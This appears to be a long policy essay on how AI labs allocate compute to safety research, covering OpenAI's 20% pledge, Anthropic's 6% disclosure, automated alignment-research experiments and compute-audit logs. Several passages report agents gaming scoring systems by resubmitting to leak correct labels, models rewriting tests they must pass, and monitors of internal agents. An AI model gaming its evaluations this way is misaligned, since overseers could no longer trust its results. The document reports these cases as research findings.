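Altman made another promise in September 2026 that outsiders have found easier to check. After Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the same access as employees, he said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, rather than an employee's access.

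Mowshowitz could make this comparison about two months after the pledge because Altman had named a clear standard and OpenAI had described the access it was giving. If the pilot leads to fuller access, he will be able to see that too. The first detailed account of the compute promise took ten months to appear and depended on people who feared for their jobs or shares. The new assessors may not be able to settle whether OpenAI kept that promise, because the resources OpenAI lists for them include source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not records of how it divided its compute.

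### Whether breaking the promise was costly

OpenAI could still keep the promise as originally worded. The four years end in July 2027, and the promised amount is now very small for a company of its size. Even if OpenAI had given superintelligence alignment no compute before December 2026, it could supply the full 0.8 fleet-years with about 2.3% of its compute from then until the deadline, again assuming that its fleet triples every year. It may already have kept the promise, but nobody outside the company can tell, because OpenAI has published neither its July 2023 total nor the compute it has used on the problem since. The common claim that OpenAI broke its 20% promise therefore goes beyond the evidence. There is good evidence that the company starved the team it had called its "chief basic research bet", and that it later described the promise in broader terms.

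The episode did have consequences for OpenAI. Leike criticised the company in public as he left, and at least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months, though not all of them over compute. OpenAI also had to restate its position in writing in response to the senators' question. Without a public number, Leike would have had less to hold his managers to, and Kahn would have had nothing to measure the team's allocation against. To that extent the promise tied OpenAI's hands, as CSET's theory predicts. Labs that had promised no compute avoided this kind of scrutiny, which gives a cautious company a reason not to promise any.

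But OpenAI benefited from the promise before it was criticized for it. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the announcement had worked well for keeping staff, and the magazine put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. The criticism came ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI still built what was probably the largest stock of computing power of any frontier lab by the end of 2025. A lab that cared only about its reputation could conclude from this that the benefits of a vague promise outweigh the later criticism.

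A lab that intends to keep its promise can make the promise harder for an indifferent lab to imitate. It can state the total in GPU-hours or H100-equivalents, say which work qualifies, set an amount for each quarter and publish what it delivered. An indifferent lab that made the same promise would have to give up the chips every quarter or lie in its accounts, which is riskier than staying silent. CSET lists accounting tools for AI chips among its examples of instalment costs for the same reason. Anthropic took a step in this direction in July 2026 when it measured and disclosed its safety share, but the figure covered a single week and doesn't commit the company to anything after that.

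## Whether more computing power yields more safety research

OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had ambitious ideas that it couldn't test because managers refused it the chips. A researcher who works mainly with pen and paper would gain little from the same chips. The amount of research that a larger share of computing power for safety would produce therefore depends on the kind of work a lab's safety staff do. It also depends increasingly on AI agents, which can do some of the research and need chips to run.

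### What each kind of work needs

Theory needs the least computing power of any kind of safety work. Someone trying to define when a model is deceiving its users needs time to think and perhaps an AI assistant. Small experiments need only a little more computing power. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested ways of correcting bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method got about half an hour of training on one H200 chip, which would cost about 65 cents at the August 2025 rental price of $1.30 an hour.

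Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers run the model, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and often train a second network to sort those numbers into recognisable concepts. A rough calculation with invented figures gives the scale. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of one), and researchers record it reading 10 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token:

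2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 700 hours, which would cost under $1,000. The second network costs more. If each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token and the researchers look for a million concepts, the network for one layer has 20 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which comes to about 420 GPU-hours per layer. A model with 100 layers would need 42,000 GPU-hours, or about $55,000, and the researchers have to repeat the training for each new model.

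Evaluations range from short quizzes to tasks that keep an agent busy for days. The long ones become expensive when the failure is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, the number of attempts *n* that gives evaluators a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95

and *n* is about 3,000. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour to run one research agent. At that rate, 3,000 attempts at a two-day task would cost $576,000.

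Safety training on a full-size model takes a cluster of chips even when the training is short. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for Tülu 3, an openly documented model. The model trained on those examples scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Good safety training may therefore need little data, but finding that data meant training and auditing a frontier model dozens of times.

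Monitoring needs more computing power as AI use grows, so it can become the largest part of the computing power that goes to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts went to humans.

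Anthropic's monitoring bill isn't public, but it can be guessed from OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra compute. Running 30,000 agents at $4 an hour each would cost $89 million a month, and monitoring them would add a fifth of that, or about $18 million. The true cost is probably lower, since Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its monitors may be cheaper than OpenAI's. Even at a tenth of the $18 million, a month of monitoring would cost far more than most of the experiments above. People disagree about whether monitoring should count toward the share of compute that goes to safety.

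### The claim that people and ideas are the limit

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its compute that goes to safety. The company noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). It concluded that the share doesn't directly measure a company's overall effort on safety, as reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

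The remark is surely true, but it compares safety research with a lab's most expensive activity. Most capability experiments also need much less compute than a frontier training run, and capability researchers still ask for more chips. Anthropic had a reason to make the point, since it had just reported that safety took only about 6% of its research compute.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical post from Anthropic, that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Jan Leike, one of the five authors, had complained in 2024 that his team at OpenAI was struggling for compute. Both statements can be right, because teams differ in whether they are shorter of compute or of researchers.

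Extra chips speed up safety research less if it is limited by people rather than computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the chips speeds up capability progress by 37%. If the exponent on compute were 0.2 for safety research, doubling the chips would speed it up by 15%. Nobody has measured the actual exponent for safety.

The amount of compute safety researchers use may also not show how much they need, because people choose questions that fit the chips they have. Wen and colleagues picked two small models for their experiment partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. A team that expects to be refused a large cluster will probably not spend months designing an experiment for one. Low use of compute could therefore mean that the work needs little, or that researchers have stopped asking for more.

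### Nine agents and one problem

AI agents could weaken the argument about people, because a lab can run more agents whenever it has the chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still take compute. Wen and colleagues tested how far this holds for safety research in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026.

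They chose the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which humans supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher was an open model with half a billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It learned from the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong.

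The score was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A student that is trained on the teacher's labels instead and reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 0.97. They cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and otherwise let it choose, run and interpret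 its own experiments. Without the different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

A language model represents similar examples with similar numbers, so one of the agents compared each of the teacher's labels with those on neighbouring examples. A label that differed from its neighbours was more likely to be wrong. The agent combined this check with three others, kept the best half of the examples and trained the student on those, which recovered 0.75.

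The comparison with humans somewhat favours the agents. The human researchers worked for a week and only adapted existing methods, while the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents used this to cheat, for example by changing the answer to a single question and resubmitting to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the system. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

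Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to other tasks. It recovered 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, and the coding figure was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding performance worse.

The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the small models, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at full size. Wen and colleagues suspect that they got too little information from the larger model because they asked it only for a one-token choice between the two answers. A test of one idea in one setup provides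 little evidence about whether agents' discoveries can work on frontier models, but it does show that a high score on small models is weak evidence that a method will help a lab's products.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues gave agents a more practical job. They chose ten known model failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safeguards, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the result. They continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

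Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one and 0.1 on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. If a method left the model's score on any benchmark unchanged, its overall score was zero, so agents couldn't succeed by training for one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

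For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each of these failures. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

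Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher earned for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, which adds about $100. These figures exclude the literature survey, the monitors and the scoring, but even several times the total would be a small sum for a lab.

In the same study, agents that began with a human researcher's idea did no better over 30 runs than agents that chose their own direction. A shortage of ideas from experienced researchers therefore doesn't seem to be what limits progress on failures like these. But humans had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

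Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems without a clear score. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because human judges may miss their mistakes. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

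### How many chips the agents could use

At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, 6% of its research compute was worth about $13.7 million a week. That would pay for 760 experiments like the one with nine agents. If safety got a quarter of all the company's compute, as the AI Futures Project proposed in August, it would have about $86 million a week, enough for nearly 4,800 experiments, which would need 43,000 agents. Anthropic was already running about 30,000 agents for all its research and engineering in August, so it could plausibly run that many.

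Anthropic's safety staff seem to rely on AI agents more than the rest of the company. Mint reports that safety took about 6% of research compute in the week Anthropic measured, but 12% of the research compute that agents directed. Agents therefore directed twice as large a share of safety's compute as of research compute overall. This may be partly because people still direct the largest training runs, which count as capability work.

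Finding 4,800 suitable problems a week looks harder. Each would need a score that agents can improve but can't easily fake, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the new bottleneck. People would also have to check the results. If each experiment took a researcher a day to review, a week's worth would occupy 960 people full-time. AI reviewers could do some of this work, though Anthropic wants humans to inspect the results and the methods.

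Safety teams could therefore use a large share of a lab's chips to run agents, which answers the objection that they would have no use for so many. This doesn't show that a large share is necessary. Both experiments cost so little that a lab could run hundreds like them within its existing safety budget. If it isn't doing so, it probably lacks good problems or people to check the answers.

The better argument for more compute is that ideas that succeed in small experiments still have to be tested at full size. Anthropic tried one of its agents' ideas on a production model, and testing the others would take many more full-size runs. Chen and colleagues also expect the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each test of a remedy would take much longer than half an hour. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, even if a lab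 gave both kinds of research the same number of agents. More chips would help with the slow tests, but they wouldn't provide a way to score problems that nobody knows how to measure.

### Researchers outside the labs

Because small experiments are cheap, universities and nonprofits can run many of them. A $1 million grant would cover about 55 experiments the size of Anthropic's. Wen and colleagues have also published their code. Outsiders can work on fairly large models too. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on an open model with 72 billion weights. At $4 an hour each, the agents would have cost about $8,000, plus the cost of the chips used to train and test the model.

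Outsiders who study the strongest models, however, need the labs' cooperation as well as money. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. They give it compute that it might struggle to afford, but the companies it assesses can stop supplying them.

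A safety floor that counted donated compute, as the AI Futures Project suggests, could make such support more dependable. Donated chips still wouldn't let an outside team repeat the trials on Claude Sonnet 4 or the unfinished Opus 4.8, because the trials required the models' weights and Anthropic's own training systems. Outside groups can find promising methods on open models, but they need a lab's help to learn whether those methods work on the systems that worry them most.

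## Whether safety work can be told apart from capability work

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a measurement of how much of its computing power goes to safety. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research compute. A lab can count GPU-hours precisely, but it has to judge which jobs were for safety, and many jobs make a model both safer and more capable.

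### What Anthropic measured

The figure appeared on 17 September, days after Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well staff can oversee AI agents. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. The company included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". However, the number of chips and the hours they ran are much easier to verify than the reason for running them.

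Anthropic measured only the compute used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, so its figures exclude the chips used to serve customers. It counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety, according to Infobae. Soni reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative.

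Anthropic also looked separately at research that AI carried out, and found that 12% of the compute used for it went to safety. The two figures together limit how much of the research AI can have been doing. If AI-driven research took a fraction *a* of research compute, its safety part was 0.12*a*, which can't be more than the 0.06 that went to safety altogether:

0.12*a* ≤ 0.06, so *a* ≤ 0.5

AI-driven research therefore took at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it took 20%, its safety work would have accounted for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3.6 would have come from the 80% that people directed, making safety's share of human-directed research 4.5%.

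One week is a short sample. A training run that raised total research compute by half would lower a safety share from 9% to 6%.

Some press reports misdescribed the results. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's total covered only research compute, and safety's share of all its compute was only about 4%. Monitoring is also just one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute, whereas Soni and Infobae give it as safety's share of AI-driven research. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety as one way to use such measurements, but the 6% was the amount safety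 work used that week, not an amount reserved for it.

How a lab counts mixed work can change its reported safety share far more than any of these errors. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research compute for work that helps only safety, 20% for mixed work and 74% for work that helps only capability. Its reported safety share would be 6% if it counted all the mixed work as capability, 26% if it counted all of it as safety, and somewhere in between if it split the mixed work. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, that difference of 20 percentage points would have been worth about $46 million a week.

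### Four hard cases

Labs have long trained chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the lab trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that refuse to help a poisoner and answers with working code, the chatbot learns both to refuse and to write better code, in a single training run on the same chips.

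Suppose the run takes a million GPU-hours, and a tenth of the comparisons concern dangerous or dishonest answers. The lab could count the whole run as safety, or a tenth of it, or nothing. Counting a tenth could greatly overstate how many GPU-hours safety added, because the lab might have needed almost as many without those comparisons. Under Anthropic's rule the run would probably count as capability, since most of the comparisons are about usefulness. Dean and Larsen would certainly count it that way, because they list training more capable AIs among the central examples of capability work.

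Models that game their tests are harder to classify. They score well without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests that their code has to pass. Fixing this makes a model more honest, but also better at writing the working code that customers want. Some of the remedies that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 help capability more than others. Cleaning up tasks that a model can exploit gives the lab better training data, which improves the product. Hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders is much closer to pure safety work, because it adds little capability and might even slow the model's learning by giving the graders less information.

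Neither remedy needs many GPU-hours by itself. The total becomes large if a lab has to repeat a training run because the first model learned to cheat. The lab could say it repeated the run only for safety, but the run also produces a model it can sell.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's safety figure includes evaluations, and running a test doesn't improve the model. But a set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring is also good training material, and capability researchers can learn from the results what the model still can't do. Evaluators may even have to train a copy of the model on the dangerous task to find out how good it could get. That training is safety work if they then delete the copy, but it is also capability research if the lab uses the same training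 for its next release.

The right label can therefore depend on what the lab does after the job finishes. Dean and Larsen's log would help, because they class evaluations as internal inference, and the lab would have to record whether the output of each internal inference job feeds into training. The log would not show whether a researcher read the results and got an idea for a better training method.

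The classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse don't make the main model more capable, but they have commercial value because they let a lab sell a model it might otherwise have to hold back. The compute they need also grows with customer use. Suppose classifiers need a tenth as much compute as the models they protect. If serving customers rises from 30% to 60% of a lab's compute, the classifiers' share rises from 3% to 6%. A lab that counted them as safety could raise its reported safety share by three percentage points without doing any new research or protecting each customer any better.

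Dean and Larsen avoid this by putting classifiers in a separate category. Anthropic uses research compute as the total, which has a similar effect because screening customers' requests is part of serving them rather than research. Experiments to develop a better classifier would still count as research.

Monitors that watch a lab's own research agents are harder to classify, because the lab needs them only if it runs those agents. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the lab would link each monitor to the jobs it watches. It could then report monitoring as extra compute for those jobs, much as OpenAI does with its figure of about 20%, and leave it out of the safety share.

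### Three rules with different purposes

How far the rules differ depends on what the mixed work is like. Suppose that of the hypothetical lab's 20 points of mixed work, 5 help mainly safety, 5 help both aims equally and 10 help mainly capability. Anthropic's treatment of ties implies that work counts as safety if it helps safety more. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | What counts as safety | Share of research compute |
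|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's | Only work with no capability benefit | 6% |
| Anthropic's | Also work that helps safety more than capability | 11% |
| OpenAI's wording, read as broadly as possible | Any work that helps safety | 26% |

Anthropic's figures are conservative only compared with rules that count more work as safety. If some of the work behind its 6% also improved its models, Dean and Larsen would put the share lower.

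OpenAI's wording, Altman's 2024 phrase "safety efforts across the entire company", doesn't settle how to count work that serves both safety and capability. The 26% is the highest figure for research that this wording could justify, and including classifiers and monitoring would raise it further.

Anthropic's rule fits the question most outsiders ask, which is what a lab's research is mainly for. But it counts each project entirely or not at all, so a slight change of opinion can reclassify a large project. If staff decided that the 5 points of evenly balanced work helped safety slightly more, the hypothetical lab's share would rise from 11% to 16% without any change in the work. Giving each project partial credit would avoid such jumps, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the fraction.

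Dean and Larsen's rule seems to leave less to judgement, but someone still has to decide what counts as a minimal effect. They count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability work, yet describe the remaining research as having "minimal" effects. Excluding all work with any such effect would leave very little safety research, because an interpretability study might reveal why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic, and a study of deception might help the lab build a more reliable product. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases and think the exact definition matters little, as long as a lab can't gain much capability from work outside the capability category. That standard is sensible for a ceiling on capability research, but it doesn't help determine whether a lab's safety share is 4% or 8%.

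Westover and Sheffield show how far these two purposes can diverge. They want a definition that companies can't dodge and that experts will mostly agree on. They point out that simply calling everything a lab does capability work would achieve this. They reject that definition because they want labs to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. But they suggest dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it makes the definition too hard to apply, in which case every lab's measured safety share would be zero.

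A strict rule could also distort research in a lab that has to meet a safety floor. Suppose one method makes models more honest and also more useful, while another makes them slightly more honest and has no other benefit. Only the weaker method would count towards the floor, so managers would have a reason to prefer it.

The overlap also affects how much a lab risks by promising a fixed share in advance. In Gan's economic model, a lab loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. If the AI Futures Project is right to assume that it does, a lab needs to know how much its safety programme advances capability as well as how each project is labelled.

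A lab could make its figures much more useful by reporting mixed work separately. The hypothetical lab would publish 6% safety, 20% mixed and 74% capability, and readers could decide for themselves how to count the mixed work. Staff would still have to decide which projects were mixed, but not whether each one benefited safety or capability more.

### Counting publications instead

Labs publish little about their compute, so outsiders have looked for substitutes for compute figures. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) classified 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety if its safety probability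 rounded up to one. Finke fitted a curve to each lab's results to show how its safety share had changed.

The share rose at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

The method has several weaknesses, some of which Finke points out. It gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and DeepMind's index of papers isn't comparable with a company blog. Rounding also discards information. A publication whose title the model rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would not count as safety, even though safety was its most likely topic. The samples are small, too. Anthropic published about 17 posts a year, and if half of one year's posts were about safety, a 90% confidence interval based on that year alone would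 extend about 20 percentage points either side. Finke's curves also use the neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals, but the labs' intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

When Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that its count had missed the many safety posts Anthropic puts on a separate alignment blog. Finke agreed to add them in a new version. The fall it found at Anthropic may therefore partly reflect where the company publishes. The company may also have started to write more about its products, as Finke suggests, without doing less safety research.

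A more serious objection from the forum is that labs seldom publish research that would help competitors build better models. Safety findings are less sensitive, so they make up a larger share of a lab's publications than of its research. If a lab completed 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, then published 8 of each, half of its publications would be about safety, compared with a tenth of its projects. The bias can also go the other way. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Finke asked whether successful capability results might at least appear after six months or so, and was told that frontier labs rarely share them at all.

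Finke's count is therefore poor evidence of how a lab divides its compute, and a trend in the count could come entirely from changes in what the lab is willing to publish. The count does show how much safety research a lab shares with others, which has some value of its own.

### Headcounts, surveys and trials

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a broader set of 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to track how far AI is taking over AI research and whether it speeds up capability work more than safety work. Most of the team worked at GovAI, which studies AI governance. The measures include compute distribution, the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, and capital's share of research spending. Chan and colleagues consider the measures most useful in combination, because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

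A lab can count the people on its safety teams more easily than it can classify every job on its chips, and outsiders can estimate the number from public sources. But a headcount gives the same weight to a safety researcher who directs a hundred agents as to one who works alone. People may also split their time between safety and capability work. An engineer may spend the morning on a safety classifier and the afternoon on a faster training method. Recording how researchers spend their time would deal with that, though Chan and colleagues expect it to take somewhat more effort.

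They recommend that companies check whether safety is keeping up by testing how well AI performs each kind of research and asking staff how much AI speeds up their work. A more demanding option is a randomised trial that compares people with AI on research tasks. These measures can detect changes that a compute share would miss. Suppose AI makes capability researchers three times as productive and safety researchers one and a half times as productive, while safety's share of compute stays at 6%. If Greenblatt's formula holds for both kinds of research, capability progress speeds up by a factor of 1.83 and safety progress by a factor of 1.25. Relative to capability progress, safety progress has then slowed by nearly a third.

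Chan and colleagues think something like this could happen because safety is harder to measure than capability. A model that hides its misbehaviour may appear to be getting safer when it isn't. Anthropic's July figures show where the agents worked, not how much they achieved, so they don't settle the question.

Surveys also have the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's informal polls. A safety team that wants more chips might also have reason to report that it is falling behind. Trials would be more reliable, but they are expensive, and a trial with short tasks provides little evidence about research that takes months.

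Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. The measures they suggest reporting this way include compute distribution. Labs might be more willing to report on those terms, but the public would learn less. If three labs of equal size had safety shares of 2%, 6% and 10%, the published average would be 6%, and nobody outside the government could tell which lab had the lowest share.

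### Whether anyone has published another figure

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies disclose the share of their compute that goes to safety even less often. Anthropic said in September that it would publish its new measures regularly, but it appears not to have released a second safety share by early December 2026. EconoTimes was still reporting the July figure in late October, and Gan's revised paper used it in November. On 5 November, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress and on new safety measures, but he did not mention compute for safety.

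No other frontier lab appears to have published such a figure. OpenAI said in September that it would report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to Soni. Outsiders will learn about failures from these reports, but not about the resources used to prevent them.

Labs have been more willing to share a measure of capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. Pachocki had proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

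Loss has its own drawbacks as a basis for limits, as Kaplan explains. But staff can calculate it from a model's predictions without deciding what the model is for, which they always have to do to calculate a safety share. If OpenAI reported that 10% of its research compute went to safety, nobody could tell whether it was doing more than Anthropic without knowing how OpenAI had counted the mixed work.

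## Whether outsiders can check how the computing power was used

Even with an agreed rule for mixed work, outsiders could compare two labs' safety shares only if they could check that each lab had followed it. Part of that check is fairly easy, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and a lab can hardly hide the building and power supply that a large cluster needs. Anyone with access to the site can count the chips. Data and algorithms, which labs also need, are much harder to track because people can copy them so easily.

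It is harder to find out what a job was for. One team might train a model to lie in order to test a lie detector, while another trains a model for customers on the same kind of chips for the same number of hours. The electricity meter would show no difference. To tell the jobs apart, an auditor has to read the code and data, talk to the people who ran the job, and find out what the lab did with the result.

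The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. The division between training and inference reveals little about how much compute goes to safety, because safety and capability researchers both train and run models. A lab could give all its safety chips to capability teams without changing the split. In the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly expects that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training compute or the ratio of training to inference, would not be sufficient for treaties between rival states.

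### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 tries to record enough about each job for an auditor to work out its purpose. Every entry in the lab's log gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and training | Owner, code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
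| Serving customers | Customer's login or key, model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Key, model, amount of text, transcript, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, transcript, and the jobs it watches |

A coding agent can start a training run, which can start more agents. An auditor can follow the links between log entries to see which project the whole chain belonged to. If a lab has agreed not to keep a customer's data, the log has no transcript, so the auditor can see how much computing a session used but not what the customer did with it.

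Some jobs are hard to label. One example in the proposal's sample log is a research job that used 12,400 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, or about 31,000 H100-equivalent hours. The program is called "evals.py", which sounds like an evaluation, but the dataset is called "rl-envs-v2", which sounds like reinforcement learning tasks. The job may have tested a model for dangerous behaviour or tried out training material for the next model. An auditor would have to open both files, and perhaps call the job's owner, to find out.

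The lab converts every entry in the log into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and later publishes its conversion ratios so that readers can recalculate the total with different ones. AI systems and people then label each job as capability work or something else. AI would probably have to do most of the labelling, since Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August.

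Even an honest and fairly accurate classifier can badly distort a small category. In the invented budget, capability research takes up 64% of the lab's compute and other research 4%. If the classifier mislabels 5% of the GPU-hours in each group, the lab's reported safety share is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 64% = 7%

This safety share is nearly twice the true one, while the capability research share falls only from 64% to 61%. If the classifier instead treats every doubtful job as capability work, as Westover and Sheffield would prefer, the safety share will be too low. Having people check the largest jobs could reduce the error. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks and that labs don't yet have standard methods for such measurements.

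The lab also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle. In the invented budget, idle compute is 7% of the total, more than safety research gets. An auditor would need to check that those chips were really idle.

### What the lab publishes

Dean and Larsen suggest that the lab publish its totals every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. The lab would also have to describe a random sample of about 30 projects, in which a project with twice the GPU-hours would have twice the chance of selection.

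A sample of 30 is enough to catch large-scale mislabelling. If a fraction *f* of the GPU-hours in this group really belongs to capability research, and many projects share it, the chance that at least one of them turns up in 30 draws is

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

A single disclosure has a 96% chance of exposing a lab that has misfiled 10% of its projects. For a lab that has misfiled 2%, the chance is 45%, but exposure is close to certain over a year of disclosures. These figures assume that readers can recognise a misfiled project from a short description. If they could spot only one in ten, the chance of exposing the first lab in a single disclosure would fall to about a quarter.

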